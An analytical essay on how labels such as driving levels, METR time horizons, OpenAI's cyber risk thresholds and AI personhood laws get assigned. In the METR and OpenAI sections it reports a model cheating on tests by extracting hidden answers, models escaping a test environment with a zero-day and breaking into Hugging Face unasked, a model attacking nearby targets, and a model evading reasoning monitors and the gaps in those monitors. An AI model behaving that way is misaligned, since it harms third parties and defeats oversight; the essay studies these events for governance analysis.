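The levels describe who is responsible for driving, not how well the system drives. A system designed for a driver who supervises it is Level 2, even if it goes a thousand miles without a correction. The carmaker therefore assigns the level based on its own design intent. This is partly reasonable, since a test drive cannot reveal what the maker expects of the driver. But the maker also has an incentive to assign a low level, which can spare it regulation, while giving the system an impressive name to help sell cars.

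In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. California law covered technology that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber argued that its cars fell outside the law because an employee behind the wheel was monitoring them. On that reading, no company that tested with a safety driver would have needed a permit. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars about a week after the service began.

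In letters from 2020, Tesla told the same department that a feature it sold as part of "Full Self-Driving" was Level 2. California's permit and reporting rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, so Tesla avoided them. The department challenged Tesla's advertising instead, and in December 2025 it adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers. Mercedes-Benz, by contrast, declared a system Level 3 and in 2023 obtained a California permit to use it on certain highways at up to 40 miles an hour. The Mercedes system could do less than Tesla's but had a higher level because its driver could look away from the road.

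### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a standard scale for AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of METR's tasks that take a human expert two hours.

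The collection has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds of human work to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If nobody has finished a task, METR uses an estimate.

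The model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, with no human help, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / t₅₀)^β)

Here t₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the t₅₀ and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

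To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. Then (t / t₅₀)^β must equal 1/4, which gives

t₈₀ = t₅₀ × exp(−ln 4 / β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the gap wider.

In September 2026 Huxiu reported that Astra's "independent working time" fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required reliability rose from 50% to 80%. Putting 720 and 70 minutes into the formula gives β = ln 4 / ln(720/70), or about 0.59. The same curve also gives horizons at other reliabilities:

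| Required success rate | Horizon if t₅₀ is 12 hours and β is 0.59 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | About 20 seconds |

The last rows show how much the horizon depends on the chosen reliability, but they are not measurements. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

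Huxiu's figures probably belong to another model. METR's list did not include Astra the day before its release, and METR (2026) had reported in March that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. Astra's horizons appear to be much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task such models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If β were still 0.59, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about four hours.

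METR warns against reading its time horizon as the length of time an agent can work independently. The horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 12-hour horizon might never run for 12 hours. The measure is still related to autonomy, because a long task requires many decisions that nobody checks. But it doesn't show which actions a company allows its agent to take or whether anyone can stop it.

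### How far to trust the number

METR gives many caveats about its measurements. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee, so a two-hour task might take much less time for someone who does. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on a test. It expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

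A 50% horizon is an average over tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which third a job belongs to can predict the outcome much better than someone who knows only the average.

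The estimates get less reliable as models become able to complete the longest tasks in the collection. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out the public tasks cut the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them.

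The curve can give a model a lower 50% horizon even when its results improve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, and failures on easy tasks force it to slope gently, which keeps it above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the slope could be steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

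*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, also found a problem with the human times: tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This undermines the scale's main appeal, that equal multiples of human time seem to mean equal progress.

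Critics also disagree about the direction of the error. METR suspects that its estimates for the longest tasks are too high, which would make the horizons of the best models too long, perhaps by 30%. But its averages exclude people who tried a task and failed, as *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also points out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that counting those attempts would lengthen horizons by 28% to 47%. In the same analysis, the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. The trend is therefore better evidence than any single horizon. This makes it harder to use hours to define a phrase such as "long-range autonomy", whose meaning in OpenAI's safety framework is disputed, because a threshold depends on the horizon itself, which is less certain than the trend.

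Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to how people use the trend. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own research work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. These ratios support METR's warning that its tidy tasks are a poor guide to messy work, but they do not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam is comparing company data with other people's projections.

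METR tried to address this in its November update with tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Those grades are closer to what an employer wants to know than a number of hours is, but they depend on the opinions of a few METR employees.

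### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon began a dispute over what limits to set on autonomous weapons and who could set them. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of its products in defence work.

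Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted fairly similar outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted partly autonomous weapons and did not permanently rule out fully autonomous ones. He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human involved. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement.

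"Human involvement" could still mean different things to each of them. Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to destroy any tank in a certain area, and the drones find and attack the tanks themselves. Under Directive 3000.09, the commander's decision might be an appropriate level of human judgment, provided the weapon had passed its reviews. Under Anthropic's limit, Claude could not choose the tanks. The phrase "any lawful purpose" would have let the department decide whether Claude could do so, and the department's directive permits autonomous weapons.

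OpenAI accepted different terms in an agreement with the department, announced soon after the talks with Anthropic failed. The agreement bars using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That limit relies on the department's standard, which uses the word "appropriate" without defining it.

The Pentagon's best argument was about accountability. Voters can remove a government that uses weapons badly but not a supplier, and a commander needs to know that software will work during an operation. Anthropic could answer that a company may decide what it sells, and that it knows its model's weaknesses better than any customer. The second claim is about evidence, and the directive already requires evidence that a weapon works under realistic conditions, so the department could have tested Claude's reliability without conceding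 that a supplier may set military policy.

The courts considered other questions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

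## Thresholds written in words: developers' safety frameworks

The Pentagon's directive leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined, and the department decides when a weapon meets that standard. Similarly, an AI company's safety framework describes a dangerous ability in a sentence or two, and the company decides whether its new model has that ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework led to two public disputes in 2026, one over the phrase "long-range autonomy" and the other over "of all severity levels".

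### From a description to a safeguard

A framework lists the risk domains it covers, such as cyberattacks. For each domain, the developer writes one or more capability thresholds, which describe abilities that require specific safeguards. Staff and outside experts test a new model, and a group within the company reviews the results. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, the safeguards for that threshold apply.

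OpenAI tracks three domains: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement (the ability to do AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, shows how OpenAI applies the High threshold in biology. A model reaches this threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI can't responsibly test that directly, so it uses four written tests of laboratory know-how, on the assumption that a novice would mainly lack practical laboratory skill. Each test has an "indicative threshold" based on how well experts do.

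| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The scores alone could not establish whether Astra was High. Good written answers suggest laboratory skill, and laboratory skill suggests an ability to guide a novice, but neither inference is certain. OpenAI said that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

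Anthropic and Google DeepMind have frameworks too, but word their thresholds differently. This table sets OpenAI's thresholds beside the other two companies' 2025 versions.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | Equivalent to a strong mid-career research engineer |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Fully automated AI research (2025 wording) |
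| Anthropic, May 2025 | No formal threshold, only a commitment to investigate the ability | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher; at a higher level, dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Has substantially sped up AI progress, or can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

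OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. Better defences could therefore put a model below Google DeepMind's threshold even if the model itself hadn't changed. For research, OpenAI's High level compares the model with a strong mid-career engineer, and Anthropic's lower level compares it with an entry-level researcher. A model might match the researcher but not the engineer, so a rating under one company's framework can't be converted into a rating under another's.

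### When the evidence is unclear

Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can then look for enough evidence to show that it hasn't, or treat the model as if it has, just as a hospital might isolate a patient with a suspicious rash before the lab results arrive.

OpenAI did this for cybersecurity for the first time in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI had looked at past incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently.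 It chose one test for each skill:

- professional-level hacking puzzles, for finding exploits
- CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, for consistency
- Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks, for whole operations

Passing all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Every earlier model had failed at least one, which helped OpenAI rule out a High rating for them. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and it completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

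These results did not show that the model met the High threshold, because the simulated networks were tidier than real ones and lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex also completed none of the multi-stage attacks in a harder set run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold but could not rule it out, and applied the High safeguards.

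Once a model passed the tests, anyone who wanted a lower rating therefore had to prove that it was justified. This makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. For GPT-5.3-Codex, a false alarm meant extra monitoring and identity checks for people who often did risky security work. A drawback is that "High" can then describe both a model with a proven ability and a model whose makers are unsure whether it has that ability.

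The number of tests a model must pass also varied by domain. Failing one of three cybersecurity tests had helped keep earlier models below High, but Astra failed one of four biology tests and was still treated as High. OpenAI may have good reasons for the difference, since it considers the potential harm from biological weapons especially severe, but a reader could not have predicted both ratings from the test scores alone.

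A decision that a model falls below a threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to make it. In February OpenAI used two tests of research engineering to rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. By September it had replaced both. One was close to saturation, and the other, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, turned out to include problems that nobody could solve under the test conditions. Unsolvable problems lower every model's score, which makes it too easy to conclude that a model lacks an ability. The evidence for OpenAI's February rating was therefore weaker than it had seemed, though the rating may still have been right.

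### What "long-range autonomy" had to do with it

Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to guard against their deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project accepted the High rating but said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

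OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The two sides were therefore applying different rules:

- Midas Project: a High cyber rating requires the safeguards.
- OpenAI: a High cyber rating and long-range autonomy together require the safeguards.

OpenAI's rule has a sensible purpose, because a model that can hack but soon loses track of what it is doing has fewer chances to cause trouble on its own, and a person is more likely to notice. But OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The clarification therefore came out with the first model it applied to. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were,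 OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Even under OpenAI's reading, someone still had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It concluded that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

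OpenAI was much more cautious about cybersecurity than about autonomy, though the model's ability in both was uncertain. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but it treated a lack of demonstrated autonomy as enough to avoid the safeguards. Yet OpenAI wrote in its own safety report that the model's results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". A model can improve and still fall short, but OpenAI would have found it harder to skip the safeguards if it had applied the "cannot rule out" test to autonomy too. If the threshold had been set in hours on a scale such as METR's time horizon, both sides could at least have checked whether the model met it, despite the wide margin of error.

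SB 53 made this dispute a legal question, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Before 2026, the dispute would have been about a voluntary promise. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance, so a company that misreads its own framework and then announces that it complied might violate both rules. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

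A court would have to interpret an ambiguous sentence in a document that the defendant wrote. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework is not a contract, and it is unsettled whether courts would treat it the same way. If they would not, the law gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because a vague promise is harder to break. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the law requires little of a company, which can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

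### Did the Hugging Face models reach "Critical"?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rated its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Twelve days later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which involved Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several critics who thought the models met the Critical threshold. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model did, and Johnston thought a plain reading would give the same answer. The classification mattered because OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

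A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, one about zero-day exploits (ways to attack software flaws that the makers don't yet know about) and the other about whole attacks. The known facts fit some of the wording much better than the rest.

| Wording of the threshold | Known facts about the July incident |
|---|---|
| **Exploits:** "functional zero-day exploits" | Met. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and Johnston said they had chained several |
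| "of all severity levels" | Unclear |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Doubtful. The models got out of OpenAI's test environment and into one other company |
| "without human intervention" | Met, as far as is known |
| **Attacks:** "end-to-end novel strategies" | Partly met. The attack ran from escape to break-in, but the framework's sentence gives no test of novelty |
| "against hardened targets" | Arguable. OpenAI had locked down the environment, but how well Hugging Face had protected its systems is less clear |
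| "given only a high level desired goal" | Met. Nobody had even asked for an attack on Hugging Face |

Johnston himself raised the problem with "of all severity levels". The phrase might require a model to show that it can exploit the most serious flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. It could also mean only that the model's exploits are not all minor. Security specialists commonly grade flaws from low to critical, but the threshold doesn't specify a scale or how many examples are needed at each grade.

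The critics had a better case under the condition on whole attacks, which doesn't mention severity or require many targets. The models arguably met that condition if OpenAI's test environment counts as a hardened target and the route out of it as a novel strategy, though neither point is certain. OpenAI built the environment to hold its models, which suggests that it was hardened, but their escape may mean that it wasn't hardened enough to count. By that reasoning, no successful attack could prove that a model was Critical, so the wording needs a measure of a target's defences that doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds.

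When Nolan asked about the threshold, OpenAI did not answer directly but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network responded that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, gave a partial answer. It stated that previous models, including Sol, had been assessed as High, but it did not name the unreleased model involved in the incident or go through the threshold's wording.

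The incident also revived the argument from February. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

The August announcement concerned another model, GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. After a few days of tests, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced this precautionary rating with a firm finding that Astra met the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical, and the company released it two days later.

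Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this version too, and found and used two unreported flaws in the process.

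The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's tests on real software. Security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, but could not suggest ideas. Working with up to 64 subagents, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

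That operating-system attack is close to the kind of evidence Johnston had thought the phrase "of all severity levels" might require. The evidence that Astra could do the same to "many" hardened systems is weaker, because OpenAI described only two such successes. Irregular, which tested Astra separately, found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

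The two sets of results can both be right, since Irregular may have interpreted "hardened" more strictly or given the model less time. Still, OpenAI had to generalise from a browser and an operating system to many critical systems, and its public paraphrase of the threshold made this easier. The framework requires exploits of all severity levels in critical systems "without human intervention". According to the paraphrase, Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person "guiding each step". Anyone who reads only the paraphrase would miss the phrase that caused the dispute in July.

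On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The company's safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), rates both as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that reached High for AI self-improvement. In September the original Astra had fallen short of that level. It solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's own research, which was below the indicative threshold, but OpenAI did not state the threshold when it discussed the result.

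### What the rating changed

The Critical rating affected how OpenAI developed Astra as well as how it sold the model. From 7 August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It encrypted stored copies of the model, isolated its test environments, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools. Staff could not use Astra until it had passed alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions.

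OpenAI had stopped certain large training runs for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, before it had rated any model as Critical. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls. Whether these partial pauses fulfilled the pledge to halt development depends on how much work has to stop. The pledge also lets development resume once OpenAI has itself specified the standards for a Critical model.

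The main change for customers was who could use Astra's strongest hacking abilities. After the first testers, OpenAI planned to give approved defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse more requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

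OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking someone without a request from a user. To test for this, OpenAI recreated the circumstances of the July incident, with very hard hacking tasks and tempting targets nearby. Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. A separate system reads Astra's reasoning as it works and can stop it. That system runs alongside the model, so some harm may occur before it steps in, and it does not cover one of the interfaces programmers use. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at evading such monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that is as open to interpretation as the threshold itself.

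### An outside test in December

The British government's AI Security Institute published the most relevant outside result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release. The paper describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Designers of such exercises often plant a way in, but the institute had not. Both Astra models broke in without human help during every run they completed, while Sol never succeeded.

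According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

This is good evidence for the condition on whole attacks, which OpenAI's tests on a single browser and operating system covered less directly. It also supports OpenAI's distinction between Sol and Astra, since the institute found a clear difference between them on the same network. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was right about the July incident, because a stronger unreleased model took part in it, and a model that fails one difficult test may still succeed against another target.

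The test conditions limit what the result can show about real companies. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Switching them off is appropriate here because the threshold concerns what a model can do, and the choice of safeguards is supposed to depend on that.

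### The developer as judge

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a strong argument against replacing these descriptions with fixed test scores. The two February cyber tests that OpenAI still used for the High rating, the hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, were saturated by September. A framework that defined High by those scores would soon have put very different models in the same class. If a score of 100% on ExploitBench had made a model Critical, Astra's rating would have depended partly on its memory of old flaws. Experts could spot that problem, build a newer test and try the model on real software.

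Judgment can also lead to a stricter rating than a test would. If the threshold had required a successful attack on one of Irregular's fully hardened targets, Astra would have stayed below Critical. OpenAI treats all its test results as a lower bound, because better tools, more time or further training might reveal abilities that the tests missed.

Critics reply that OpenAI interprets the wording, chooses the evidence and bears much of the burden of a high rating. The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leaders decide, so nobody outside OpenAI has to agree. When Calvin asked in July whether OpenAI disputed that the unreleased model was Critical, the company could decline to answer.

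OpenAI has nonetheless given its own models several inconvenient ratings. It classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that it had reached that level, and it delayed parts of GPT-6.2 Astra's development and release. Even Mowshowitz, who is very critical of OpenAI's safety work, praised it for admitting that Astra was High for AI self-improvement. The conflict of interest showed more clearly in February, when the rating was not in dispute. OpenAI had to interpret an unclear sentence it had written, and it chose the less demanding reading.

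OpenAI could settle such questions before testing its next model and still leave experts to judge the evidence. It could name a severity scale, explain roughly how many systems count as "many", and state which combinations of abilities trigger each safeguard. Experts would still disagree about whether a particular browser was hardened, but OpenAI would no longer be deciding what its rules mean after a model was finished and ready for release.

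## Status by declaration: personhood

A legal person is whatever the law treats as one, so a legislature deciding whether an AI system is a legal person has nothing to test. Declaring a river a person, for example, changes what its representatives can do in court. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had to test Astra before they could rate it, and calling it an AGI doesn't change what it can do.

Legal personhood is a position in the legal system that carries rights, duties and usually the ability to sue. It is easily confused with moral status, which means that a being's interests count for its own sake, and with consciousness, which means having experiences such as pain.

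Legal personhood and the capacity to suffer do not always go together. Most people think a dog's suffering matters, but American courts do not treat dogs as legal persons. A company is a legal person even though it feels nothing. In 1859, Chief Justice Roger Taney held that an enslaved woman was a "person" whom the government could prosecute for stealing mail, although the law also treated her as property.

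### Persons without minds

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two main theories of what makes something a legal person. The orthodox theory counts anything with legal rights or duties as a legal person. This test is simple, but judges still refuse to call animals persons, even though laws against cruelty arguably give them rights.

The legal scholar Visa Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of "incidents", such as owning property, making contracts, suing, and being liable for harm. No single incident is necessary or sufficient. A baby is a person even though it can't commit a crime, because it can own property and sue through a guardian. Animals have some legal protections, but not enough to count as persons.

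Neither theory requires a legal person to have a mind. New Zealand's parliament declared the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement with the Māori tribes who regard it as an ancestor. Two people, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government, act on the river's behalf. A legislature could therefore grant or deny legal personhood to an AI system whether or not the system had an inner life.

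### What the states have passed

Idaho passed the first American law of this kind in 2022. The first draft denied personhood to "animals", which would have included humans. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, replaced it with a version that used the term "nonhuman animals" and protected the status of corporations.

*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that by June 2026 at least nine states had introduced or enacted laws denying AI personhood, moral status or consciousness. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri used the list of eleven excluded categories in the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), which includes AI, weather and astronomical objects. The sponsor of Washington's bill was reacting to a city vote that gave a river rights, so AI was largely a secondary concern.

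Most of the bills have not become law. Tennessee's did in April 2026, after a 93–2 vote in the House, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94–2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. Missouri's bill failed, according to Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026). The Ohio House of Representatives' page *House Bill 469* still showed Ohio's bill in its first committee in April.

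| State | Status | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | A general definition of "person" that leaves out AI |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Government bodies "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize" it in AI |
| Tennessee | Law since April 2026 | "Person" in the state's code does not include AI |
| Oklahoma | Stalled in the Senate in 2026 | AI is not a person |
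| Missouri | Failed in 2026 | AI is "non-sentient" |
| Ohio | In a House committee in April 2026 | AI is not a person and is not conscious |

Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban on AI personhood from their bill and kept only a definition, although SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* groups the state with Idaho and Utah. A definition governs how courts read the word "person" in existing statutes, while a ban is meant to stop anyone from conferring the status at all. Utah's ban covers courts, local councils and the legislature, but a later legislature could repeal it.

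No AI had claimed personhood in any of these states. Nichols called her bill "proactive" and warned that a planned robot brothel in Texas had been about to give its robots workers' rights, but Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed this.

### A company run by an AI agent

Suppose a woman in Boise sets up a company to sell phone cases. She gives an AI agent control of the company's bank account, contracts and hiring, and signs whatever the agent sends her without reading it.

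Under Idaho's law, the company is a person and the agent is not, so the agent can use nearly all the company's legal powers without having any of its own. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, thinks the ban on AI personhood conflicts with corporate personhood in such cases. The two are formally compatible because the company holds every right, but the ban does little to limit what an AI can do through a company.

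The clause protecting corporations also has a flaw. It covers entities that Idaho law recognised "prior to July 1, 2022", which could mean individual companies or kinds of company. On the first reading, a company founded in 2025 has no protection, and someone could argue that it is an "inanimate object" and so not a person. A court would almost certainly choose the second reading, because the first is absurd.

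Utah's law gives the same result for the phone-case company but is less clear about partial rights. It defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person, without specifying whether that means all or any of them. A state senator who questioned opponents of the bill thought the legislature could still give the Great Salt Lake some rights without making it a person. On that reading, Utah could also let an AI agent hold a bank account in its own name.

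The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). A judge dismissed the case in May 2025 because the court could not properly decide it, which left the meaning of the definition open.

Tennessee's sponsors had AI-run companies in mind. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites AI-powered robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. The new definition should keep an AI out of any post that the state's code reserves for a "person". Ohio's bill goes further and would bar AI systems from leading a business, owning property or bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). But the woman in Boise holds the post herself, and neither bill clearly covers a human who does whatever the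 software tells her.

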